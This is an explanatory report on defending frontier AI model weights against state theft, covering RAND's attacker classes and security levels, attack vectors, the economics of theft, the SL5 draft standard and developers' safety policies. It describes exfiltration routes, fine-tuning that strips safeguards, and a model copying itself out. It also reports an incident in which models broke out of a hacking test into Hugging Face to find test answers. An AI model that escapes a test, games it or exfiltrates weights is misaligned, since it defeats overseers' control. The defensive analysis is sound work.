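# Protecting AI model weights from theft by states, including theft helped by insiders or by the model

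## What would be stolen, who would steal it, and what "prohibitively costly" means

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts its training data well. The weights contain nearly all of the model's capabilities, so anyone who copies them can run the model with suitable hardware and code. Most companies that build frontier models (models that match or exceed the most capable of their time) keep the weights secret. A few publish them, which makes theft unnecessary.

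The theft of an AI model's weights is a national security problem, and not only a commercial one, when the model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, or could speed up research on its own successors. A foreign state then has reason to want a copy, and it has means that no criminal or competitor can match. It may recruit an employee, and it may also get help from the model if the company lets the model work inside its systems with an employee's permissions. Specialists disagree about what companies can do against a state. Some think a sufficient defence is possible if work starts now, some would strengthen protection as models become more capable, and others expect a determined state to get in regardless.

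### The file, and what a thief needs besides

A language model computes which piece of text is likely to come next by turning the preceding text into numbers, then multiplying and adding them with its weights through many layers. The weights are stored as a very large set of files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, gave this field most of its vocabulary. RAND put the size of frontier models' weights in the terabytes and expected it to grow. A trillion weights at two bytes each, for example, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

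Producing those terabytes is expensive. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, on top of the training data and accumulated know-how. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, estimated in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that a thief avoids spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably much more when talent and infrastructure are included.

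Compared with that saving, the thief's remaining needs are modest. RAND names computing power to run the model, which it estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the architecture, the plan for how the layers fit together. Many engineers have to know the architecture, it is small enough for one of them to memorise, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. The thief also needs code to load the weights and run the model, which a competent team could write once it had the architecture. Chips are the more serious constraint, but they limit only how many copies the thief can run. A state with few accelerators, the specialised chips that run models, could use a stolen model on selected problems even if it could not run millions of copies.

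The developer also has no control over a stolen copy. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can monitor what customers ask, block some requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this to a thief who runs the model on their own computers. The stolen model will still tend to refuse dangerous requests, because the developer trained it to, but the thief can train it to stop refusing. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites an experiment on Llama 2, a model that Meta had released openly. Researchers rented a single graphics processor for about $200 and used LoRA, a cheap method of further training, to remove the model's safety features while preserving its general performance. Llama 2 is now old and small, and doing the same to a frontier model would cost more, but the cost would still be trivial for a state. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare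 and colleagues, 2026) also warns that stolen weights may come without any safeguards.

Weights are only one of a laboratory's secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND study, compares them with the techniques and design know-how behind the models. A stolen weight file gives an adversary a working capability at once, with no further research. A stolen technique helps only an adversary who can train models, but it may help with every later model too. Weights are easier to defend because they run to terabytes and a company can gather them in a few guarded places, whereas techniques can leak in a conversation at a party. But a state that fails to get the weights may still get the techniques.

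### Five classes of attacker, five levels of defence

The same intelligence service runs hundreds of cheap operations and a few very expensive ones, so "a state" is too coarse a description of the opponent. RAND therefore sorts operations by their resources into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. It matches each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a system should thwart operations of that class. The figures below are rough ceilings for each class, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them.

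| Class of operation | People and time | Budget | Tools and access at the start | Level of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | None | SL1 can likely thwart these attempts |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools, no access to the target | SL2 can likely thwart most of these efforts |
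| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with far fewer resources | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure without access; or an insider's own access | SL3 can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | SL4 can likely thwart most of these operations |
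| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the state powers listed for OC4 | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of these operations |

The last row is worded more weakly than the others, presumably on purpose, because no system has been shown to withstand OC5. RAND added in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

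An operation's budget rises a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5, the largest increase on the scale. The top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful that a leading state treats as its highest priorities. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a Pentagon budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. One operation at the top of OC5 would cost more than a quarter of that $3.7 billion, though the spending would be spread over several years.

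The SL5 Task Force's 2026 draft standard for SL5 assumes the same opponent. Its *Threat Model* page repeats the figures of about 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion. It extends protection from the weights to research code and the model's inputs and outputs, and it counts a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider.

### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND also identified 38 methods an attacker might use, which it calls "attack vectors", and grouped them into nine categories. It drew on the published record and on interviews with about thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. Nearly all of the methods have precedents outside AI.

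| Category | Vectors | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Spies infected the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, a security company, by way of four zero-days (flaws that the maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed) |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | An intruder entered Uber's systems in 2022 by deceiving targeted staff |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | The hackers behind the SolarWinds breach forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud |
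| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023 through one over-generous access token |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Researchers extracted the embedding matrices, one part of the weights, of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Seventeen families of malware used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside ones |
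| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Thieves posing as night cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | American and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and gained access to the secrets of dozens of countries |
| Human intelligence | 5 | A service gets its own candidate hired |

The length of the list matters because the categories are separate routes to the same files. Patching software does not stop a bribed engineer, and guarding the master copy perfectly does not help if a researcher has left a second copy on a less guarded server.

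RAND asked its specialists to score how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker. In one example from its press release for the study (RAND, 2024), an amateur has a less than 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software on which a model runs, and a top state has a chance above 80 per cent. The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 defences, and they count any step that brings the attacker closer to the weights as a success. A theft usually needs several steps, so the 80 per cent figure is not the chance of stealing the weights. If a theft needed four steps, each with an independent 80 per cent chance, it would succeed about 41 per cent of the time, and a well-defended laboratory should make each step far less likely to succeed. The scores are least reliable for OC4 and OC5, the most dangerous attackers, because the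 specialists agreed much less about them than about weaker attackers.

Even so, the specialists judged that eight of the vectors on the map were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that has stopped every attack by ordinary hackers may never have faced these eight, so defending only against criminals could leave it exposed to more capable attackers.

### When an operation stops paying

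No defence reduces the chance of theft to zero, so the practical aim is to make theft a bad bargain. Let *p* be an operation's chance of success, *V* the value of the weights to the attacker, and *C* the cost of the operation to the attacker. The operation is prohibitively costly when

*p* × *V* < *C*

and the break-even chance of success is *C* divided by *V*.

If a set of weights is worth $10 billion to a state and stealing them costs $1 billion, the full budget of OC5, the state breaks even at a 10 per cent chance of success. A defence that leaves it a 5 per cent chance is enough to deter it, because it would be paying $1 billion for an expected gain of $500 million. But if the state already has the zero-days, tapped cables and trained officers, and the operation adds only $50 million to its spending, the break-even chance drops to 0.5 per cent. The same defence would no longer deter it,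 because it would be paying $50 million for the same expected gain. The company would have to keep the chance of success below 0.5 per cent.

RAND argues that security against states should be measured by the added cost of attacking one more target. States routinely develop and maintain attack capabilities and use them in many operations. When a state considers another target, it has already spent the development money, so only the added cost affects its decision. Analysts often use the total cost of breaking a system instead, for instance by estimating that a way to run code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. RAND's own figures for OC4 are consistent with counting only the added cost. A budget of $10 million for 100 people over a year is $100,000 per person, which covers little more than wages, so the "vast infrastructure" they use must have been paid for from another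 budget.

The added cost includes the risk of exposure, even though this is not a direct expense. Each use of a zero-day risks the victim discovering it, and once the software's maker fixes the flaw, the state loses it for every other operation. Exposure may also lead to expulsions, sanctions or retaliation. A company that is good at detecting intruders therefore raises *C* as well as lowering *p*, even if it detects some of them too late to stop the theft.

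Much depends on *V*, the term we know least about. If stolen weights were worth only the training cost they save, say the $200 million of Gemini Ultra, an OC5 operation at full price would lose money even if it were certain to succeed, and one with an added cost of $50 million would need a 25 per cent chance of success to break even. A rational state also won't pay more for a theft than for the cheapest other way to get a similar model, including the cost of any delay. The case for planning against OC5 therefore rests on models worth far more than they cost to train. *Threat Model* considers such models. Its main use case is a laboratory close to fully automated AI research, where the model earns more by making discoveries and improving its successors than by serving customers. A value of $10 billion could be far too low for such a model, but it is surely too high for an ordinary chatbot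 that competitors will overtake within the year.

The inequality simplifies in other ways. A government that fears falling behind a rival may not weigh expected gains as an investor would. It can also try more than once. RAND's scores refer to a single operation, and according to the study, many attempts add up to a higher chance of success. A hundred independent attempts with a 1 per cent chance each would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since defenders learn from those they notice and attackers learn from all of them, but a state that finds one attempt worthwhile has little reason not to try again.

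### The public record

Frontier model weights have already leaked, and nobody can recall copies once they circulate on the internet. No publicly known leak came through a state. By 2024, RAND had counted one certain leak of a model that was then among the most capable, and a second, debatable case. RAND's study cites press reports on LLaMA, a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023, and on a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

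Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, which holds if LLaMA and the Mistral model count as leaks. In the best-known AI security breach since then, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test of their hacking abilities and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the models used a zero-day and stolen credentials, and that they were looking for the answers to their test. The breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. Neither ITPro's account nor the Reuters report in TechCentral, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, mentions stolen frontier weights.

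This silence is weak evidence that no state has a copy. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing to alert the victim. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before discovery, and cites a median of five years between an attacker's discovery of a zero-day and its detection by an outsider. Many of the national security specialists it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state would want to hide the theft so that it could keep using the model undisturbed, and the company might prefer not to tell its investors.

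The less often such thefts become public, the less the absence of reports proves. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 20 per cent chance that some state had stolen frontier weights by now. If nine in ten such thefts had become public by this stage, the absence of any report would cut that estimate to about 2 per cent. If only one in ten had, the estimate would fall to about 18 per cent.

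## The view that state-proof security can be built if work starts now

Some specialists argue that companies could protect future models even against top-priority state operations (OC5), provided they begin preparing now. A state may already hold a copy of some current model, but the models it would want most do not exist yet. Proponents of this view include researchers at RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, a think tank) and the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The task force's technical members include security engineers from frontier laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators. All three groups accept that laboratories are not ready for an OC5 attack today. They argue that weights are easier to contain than most secrets, but that defences exploiting this advantage take years to build.

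### A secret too big to memorise

IAPS, in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, calls model weights "uniquely defensible assets" because they are so large. Two terabytes of weights come to 16 trillion bits, whereas a common type of cipher key is 256 bits long, and a spy could write it on a slip of paper as 64 characters. Nobody can memorise the weights or pass them on in conversation, and it is hard to move so much data unnoticed. By contrast, a valuable research technique may take up only a couple of lines of code, according to the 2025 talk *Security* by Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the Task Force.

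RAND's second reason is that most work with a model requires running it, and very little requires reading the weights themselves, so a company can let its staff use the weights through an interface that never hands them over. RAND describes such an interface for further training. It accepts a researcher's inputs and returns only the results of the model's last layer. The researcher's program then sends back corrections to those results and receives the corresponding corrections to the inputs.

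Such an interface needs careful design, because even a function that reports a single weight per request could let a thief copy all of them by calling it repeatedly. RAND also notes that many existing tools, including popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, give the user full access to the weights.

These advantages exist only where a company has designed its buildings and networks to exploit them. A thief with a portable drive can still carry the weights away, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is modest for a data centre, would send out two terabytes in under half an hour. The weights' size stops a thief who has to rely on memory or on a slow hidden channel. To stop other thieves, the company must keep portable drives and fast outside connections away from the weights.

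### Building the option early

The first version of the Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers only measures that companies must plan years in advance, such as secure buildings and chips. An accelerator's security features have to be in its design before tape-out, when the designer sends the finished plan to the factory. A laboratory that asks for them later has to wait for another generation of chips. A vetting organisation also needs interviewers, lawyers and monitoring systems before it can clear anyone for sensitive work.

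Companies are building data centres very quickly. According to IAPS, American operators raised their spending on physical assets by 40 per cent between 2022 and 2024 and planned to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres. IAPS argues that including security features from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them to a finished site, and that some features cannot be added later. The owner of a new data centre without them may therefore have to rebuild it or keep the most sensitive models out of it.

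The Task Force wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It does not ask them to work under SL5 rules today. The rules slow research down, and a company could reasonably refuse them for a model that does not need them. Suppose that a suitable site takes three years to build, and that a laboratory's model becomes able to automate AI research at the start of 2029. If the laboratory began building at the start of 2026, it can move the model within six months. If it waits for the model before building, it will run its most valuable model behind weaker defences until 2032.

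Preparing early can be worthwhile even when the need is uncertain. Suppose a laboratory sees a one in four chance that it will need SL5, and expects to lose $20 billion if it needs SL5 and doesn't have it. Preparation is then worth up to $5 billion. These figures are invented, but a critic of starting early would have to dispute the chance, the loss, or whether today's preparations would still be useful when SL5 was needed.

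The timetable is tight even on the Task Force's own assumptions. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028, which is no later than the date by which they hope SL5 will be available. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the default path SL5 will probably come too late for the start of automated AI research. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. This was her own impression, since the laboratories do not publish such ratings. She thought the effort was about three years late but still worth making, because even an incomplete defence would make attacks much more expensive. This is a sensible answer to the objection that SL5 may arrive unfinished.

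A company that has prepared the option of switching to SL5 may still not use it. If its model has just begun to automate research, the company has a great deal to lose by slowing down, and its competitors may not slow down with it. Switching also wouldn't remove a chip with a hidden back door that was already installed, or an engineer whom a foreign service had recruited in 2027. Laboratories that want the option therefore need to protect their hiring and their supply of parts during the years of preparation, before the rest of SL5 takes effect.

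### What RAND's benchmarks add at SL4 and SL5

RAND's 2024 study lists measures for each security level, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. A laboratory at SL3 has already gathered its weights in a few central places, blocked direct reading of them and allowed no more than 20 people to make copies. However, SL3 is designed to stop criminals and ordinary insiders, and states have more zero-days and more patience than these attackers.

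At SL4, RAND's design does not rely on software or general-purpose machines at the most critical points. The weights sit in a protected setup, which may be a single server or a whole data centre, and every connection to the outside passes through special hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. An intruder who takes over an ordinary gateway computer can make it do almost anything, but could do far less with a simple circuit that only passes requests in and answers out. RAND also adds confidential computing, which protects the weights while a chip is using them, and a hardware limit on outgoing data.

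Daily work changes too. An engineer who alters the code around the weights must wait a set time, such as 24 hours, before the change takes effect. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change on one and approve it on the other while both employees were asleep. Machines with access to the weights can run only approved software. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict review, because they depend on so many other packages. If they failed, the laboratory would have to secure them at great effort or write its own.

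| Part of the defence | Added at SL4 | Added at SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the weights | A protected setup with a few defined outside connections | A completely isolated network, or tamperproof devices that run the model but cannot release its weights |
| Entry | Guards and digital systems stop any one or two people from entering without further approval | Armed guards at all times; nobody works with the system alone |
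| Devices | No phones, laptops or USB sticks near the weights | Frequent inspections for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables |
| Leaked signals | Protection against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks | Added noise and delays; computing time that does not depend on the weights |
| Suppliers | Source-code audits for all hardware; approved software only | Software and hardware made in-house or recommended by exceptionally reliable sources |
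| Security team | About 100 people, at least ten with first-hand experience of state-level attackers | A dedicated team that searches for zero-days |
| Independent layers of defence | Four | Eight |

At SL5, the weights can be stored in two ways. The first is on a completely isolated network, which suits training and research. The second is in a device modelled on the hardware security modules that guard the most important keys of the internet's certificate system. The device would hold the weights in a tamperproof case and let users run the model or train it further, but it would have no function for reading the weights out. RAND considers the device more robust and expects every model in production to use one, though in 2024 it knew of none that existed.

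RAND concluded that SL5 was not possible at the time, even though it had left out measures that would need new scientific research. Engineers still had to develop and test the devices, and RAND thought that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to implement all of SL5.

The number of layers matters because RAND expects a leading state to have many zero-days at once. RAND counts a layer as independent if it should hold even when all the others have failed completely. If a state has an even chance of beating each layer, it would get through two layers 25 per cent of the time, four about 6 per cent and eight about 0.4 per cent. A theft with an added cost of $50 million and a prize worth $10 billion breaks even at a 0.5 per cent chance of success, so with eight layers it would lose slightly more than it gained on average.

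But the chances multiply in this way only if nothing defeats several layers together. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that one event, such as a state recruiting a senior administrator or exploiting a back door in a shared component, defeats all eight layers, the state's chance of success rises to about 2.4 per cent. The laboratory would then gain more from finding the shared weakness than from adding a ninth layer.

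The benchmarks are expert judgements, and no published test has measured them against a real state operation. As with the feasibility scores, RAND's specialists disagreed most about the top of the scale, especially about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. The list is a reasonable starting point for a laboratory planning against states, but it is not evidence that following it would make a laboratory safe.

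### An overlay for the highest level

RAND did not intend its benchmarks as a standard. IAPS observed that AI data centres had no security standard of their own and urged governments to develop one in phases, from current best practice up to protection against sophisticated states. The Task Force, a private group, attempted the top phase in its draft, version 0.1 of March 2026. The draft contains 43 controls in 10 families and is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

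An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording, fills in its blanks and adds guidance. For example, one NIST control requires an organisation to disable or remove conferencing equipment, such as cameras and microphones, but leaves the organisation to name the systems and work areas. Thiergart and colleagues fill these blanks with all systems and devices in the secured areas of an SL5 site. A company that already follows the catalogue can therefore see what SL5 would change.

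NIST and the Task Force start from very different security requirements. In an outline for its AI overlays, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation has adopted the catalogue's moderate baseline. The Task Force plans to build its complete overlay on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

The 43 controls cover only the parts of SL5 with long lead times, and some are more developed than others. Fourteen concern the purchase and supply of parts, and ten of those mainly refer to NIST's existing supply-chain guidance. The new ideas are in the controls for networks and accelerators and in a separate chapter on buildings.

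The design places isolated networks, called weight enclaves, inside a larger one, the SL5 Network. Staff use the SL5 Network for most research, and it has no connection to outside networks. The enclaves hold the protected models and the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave must fit within one building, and no network may link two enclaves directly. An enclave runs only code that the laboratory has tested and signed. The signature is a cryptographic value computed from the entire program, so the accelerator can refuse to run any program altered after approval.

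The standard allows the SL5 Network to cover several sites, including city offices. Thiergart had stressed in her talk that frontier engineers would not move to a data centre in the desert, and under this arrangement they do not have to. However, encrypted traffic between buildings has to travel through places the laboratory does not control. Each such link must therefore pass through at least two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The air gap thus depends partly on encryption, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even several devices in a row can secure a long-distance link against a state.

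### Rooms for secrets

The Task Force's rules for buildings draw on ICD 705, the directive under which American intelligence agencies build rooms for their most sensitive information. Every machine on the SL5 Network, including researchers' terminals, must be inside such a room, called a Red Zone in the draft. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also muffles speech. Wireless devices are banned, as are windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a small vestibule with interlocking doors, so nobody can follow an authorised colleague in. Alarms must bring a response within five minutes if protected material is stored in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers.

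The rules also cover leaked signals. A working computer gives off faint radio waves, and its power consumption varies with what it is computing, so an attacker with good instruments may be able to infer secrets such as encryption keys from outside. IAPS thinks current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this, and notes that independent researchers find it hard to check because the designs are not public. An SL5 building therefore needs radio shielding and equipment that smooths its power supply. Racks in a weight enclave also need their own shielding, which must cut the power of escaping signals by a factor of ten billion (100 decibels) at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

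Cables that carry traffic from a weight enclave out of the Red Zone must run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted. The intelligence agencies' usual rules require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

Governments have long experience with rooms of this kind, so the building rules are among the better-founded parts of the draft. That experience may not transfer completely, because every pipe and power line that crosses the barrier has to preserve the shielding, and an AI data centre needs far more power and cooling than an office where analysts read secret reports. Thiergart and colleagues expect that the directive may need updating for AI data centres, and they have not settled how to isolate power and cooling systems that several Red Zones share. The draft also lets the company's own chief security officer or site manager approve the building, and they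 are unsure whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval.

### One research job from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to train a protected model further on new chemistry papers, to see whether it becomes better at planning experiments. Because the papers come from the internet, they first enter a staging area physically separate from the laboratory's internal systems. Software there checks them for text planted to corrupt or manipulate a model, and a person reviews what it flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker. They require laboratories to invest in better methods, but do not know whether any will be found.

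The researcher writes her code on the outer SL5 Network. She can work in a city office, but it must be a Red Zone, so she leaves her phone outside and uses a wired terminal. Unless she has passed the highest tier of vetting, someone who has must stay with her the whole time. On this network, she can test her program on a less sensitive model, or let an AI model write and run experiments in a confined environment with few privileges. This code doesn't need the full human review because it can't access the protected weights.

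The protected model is in an enclave, where the rules are stricter. The researcher cannot open a session there and experiment. She submits her training program, the laboratory tests and signs it, and the enclave's accelerators check the signature before they run it. If the laboratory classes the job as sensitive, two people must authorise it. If the program crashes, she has to correct it on the outer network and submit it again, so even a five-minute repair has to wait for another review.

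She gets back only a small amount of data: test scores, perhaps a chart, and some of the model's answers. The newly trained weights stay in the enclave because they are as valuable as the old ones. The model's internal calculations can take up far more space than its answers, so to study them she has to send in a program that analyses them there and returns a summary. The draft suggests other ways to reduce the data sent out, such as deleting the model's written reasoning and sending only the final answer. To move the whole model to another building, staff have to carry it there on encrypted storage.

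Now suppose a foreign service has recruited her. She can write any code she likes on the outer network, but the weights are not there. She could submit a program that hides pieces of the weights in its sample answers. If the reviewers miss it, the outbound cap, a hardware limit on how much data can leave the enclave per second, still restricts what she receives. The cap does not protect the research techniques she knows.

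The arrangement is meant to confine the slow procedures to where the weights are. Thiergart had warned that the strict compartments of government secrecy programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and a fast outer network with a slow inner one is a plausible compromise. How well it works depends on how often researchers need the enclave. Teams that mostly run small experiments may hardly notice the delays, but a team studying the internals of the most capable model would spend much of its time waiting for signatures.

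### Sites that only run finished models

Much of this friction comes from research, and a site that only runs a finished model (inference) can avoid most of it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for such sites that is intended to meet SL5. RAND thinks builders could start on them using proven technologies. This is more optimistic than its 2024 assessment, but it applies to a much narrower task.

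The design divides the site into partitions that can exchange data only by defined routes. An intruder who breaks into the partition that receives questions therefore gets no direct access to the one that holds the weights. Some of the routes are data diodes, which are links whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. A simple version is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so no software fault can send anything backwards. Answers still have to leave the site, and the designer has to make sure that nothing else leaves with them.

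Formal methods can prove mathematically that a program or circuit obeys a stated rule for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing checks only some inputs. RAND wants such proofs for the rules by which partitions exchange data, and formal methods for the components that most need to be reliable. These proofs are practical only for small designs, which is one reason RAND leaves out every feature the site does not need, from the overall plan down to the circuits. A proof also covers only what its authors thought to specify, so if they left out radio emissions or a guard who takes bribes, it offers no protection against either.

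An inference site suits these methods because it runs fixed software, never has to change the weights, and handles questions and answers that are tiny compared with the model. Its owner must accept limited connectivity and restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends such sites for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, and does not present them as a replacement for commercial data centres. This partly answers a question Thiergart raised in 2025 about whether a laboratory could run its models for users at all under SL5. It probably could for a small group of users, but the design so far offers little for the millions who use a public chatbot.

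The word "proven" applies to the individual parts. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so whether the parts will work together against a state has not yet been tested.

Training is harder to protect this way. The weights and the code that updates them change constantly, thousands of accelerators must exchange large amounts of data, and researchers want to try new, unreviewed methods. When RAND considered a tamperproof device for training in 2024, it could not say how much freedom to give researchers over the training procedure, how the devices should share updated weights, or how to stop a thief from reconstructing the weights from the information that training produces. It therefore expected initial training to take place on an isolated network, where people and software have much freer access to the weights.

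Some laboratories may want to spread a single training run over several data centres, but the SL5 draft forbids direct network links between enclaves and requires large transfers to be carried on physical storage. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make such training infeasible. Their one suggestion, which they call speculative, is for each site to train separately and for couriers to carry updates between sites once a day. That might suit some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, but it would differ greatly from current practice.

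A state does not need to attack a secure inference site if it can copy the same weights from the laboratory where they were trained.

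## The view that protection should rise with what a model can do

Strict security slows research, and most models are not dangerous enough to justify SL4 or SL5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore tie security to capability in their published safety policies. Each policy sets thresholds, such as a model's ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes the protection a model needs once it crosses one. Google DeepMind (2025) says it aims to address risks "in proportion to their severity".

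As a hypothetical example, if moving up one security level cut the yearly chance of theft from 20 to 5 per cent and cost $3 billion in slower research, the move would be worthwhile when a theft would do more than $20 billion of harm. Theft of a model that writes advertisements would do far less harm than that, while theft of one that can design a new pathogen could do far more.

The right level of protection also depends on who could do the harm. A model that can help science graduates make a known toxin adds little to the abilities of a state that already employs weapons scientists. On this view, the company can leave that state out of its security plans and focus on thieves whom the model would make more dangerous.

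### Promises and recommendations

The policies differ in how firmly they commit the companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, recommends a RAND level for each threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states requirements but lets OpenAI relax them if a competitor does less.

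| Developer | Capability threshold | Security level | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | At least its existing "ASL-3" protections | A company plan; Anthropic expects to meet its industry recommendation too, without a guarantee |
| Anthropic | Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons | Plan: at least ASL-3. Industry recommendation: roughly SL4 | A company plan; SL4 is only a recommendation |
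| Anthropic | Replaces all its researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Plan: "moonshot" security research and central logs of AI development. Industry recommendation: roughly SL4 | No: the plan consists of public goals, not hard commitments, and SL4 is a recommendation. Anthropic commits to more in two situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | OpenAI's own High standard for security controls | A requirement, which OpenAI may relax if a competitor releases a comparable system with weaker safeguards |
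| OpenAI | "Critical" ability in the same fields | Not specified in 2025 | OpenAI must halt development until it has specified one; the same exception applies |
| Google | Severe added harm through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation | SL2+, which is SL2 with extra measures | A recommendation; Google may accept other security that it judges adequate |
| Google | Has substantially accelerated AI progress | SL3 | As above |
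| Google | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | SL4 | As above, and Google says the whole field must adopt it |

Even the firmer entries are voluntary policies, which the companies can rewrite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. The scores predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google's policies, and they measure what a company has written down, which may be more or less than it does.

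California law gives developers' safety frameworks some force. According to Stelling and colleagues, the state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A fine of this size would not persuade a developer to build an SL4 site. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document to show how its practices meet this law and the European Union's code of practice, and Anthropic also handles legal requirements separately. A company could therefore fall short of its safety policy without clearly breaking the law.

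### Whom ASL-3 left out

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that would become stricter as models improved. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, under ASL-3. The company could no longer rule out that the model needed this level, though it had not established that it did.

ASL-3 is easily confused with RAND's SL3, but it requires less protection. The standard, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reprints, requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and states that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through new methods of attack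 or a compromised employee, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic excluded these actors because, it said, further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

Anthropic lists employees among the attackers it covers, but a footnote limits its promise of robust controls to "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process the weights. An insider who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, counts as "sophisticated" regardless of skill and is out of scope. RAND's SL3, by contrast, should likely thwart an insider who abuses his own access.

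Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic wrote in its change log that the relevant weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that reliably defeats its safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so these employees hardly affected the risk.

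This argument is reasonable if the thief keeps the weights private, as a state has good reason to do. It fails if the thief publishes them, because many people then have a model without safeguards, and Anthropic cannot fix the leak as it could fix a jailbreak. One resentful employee could publish the weights, so the number of employees with access is a poor measure of the damage.

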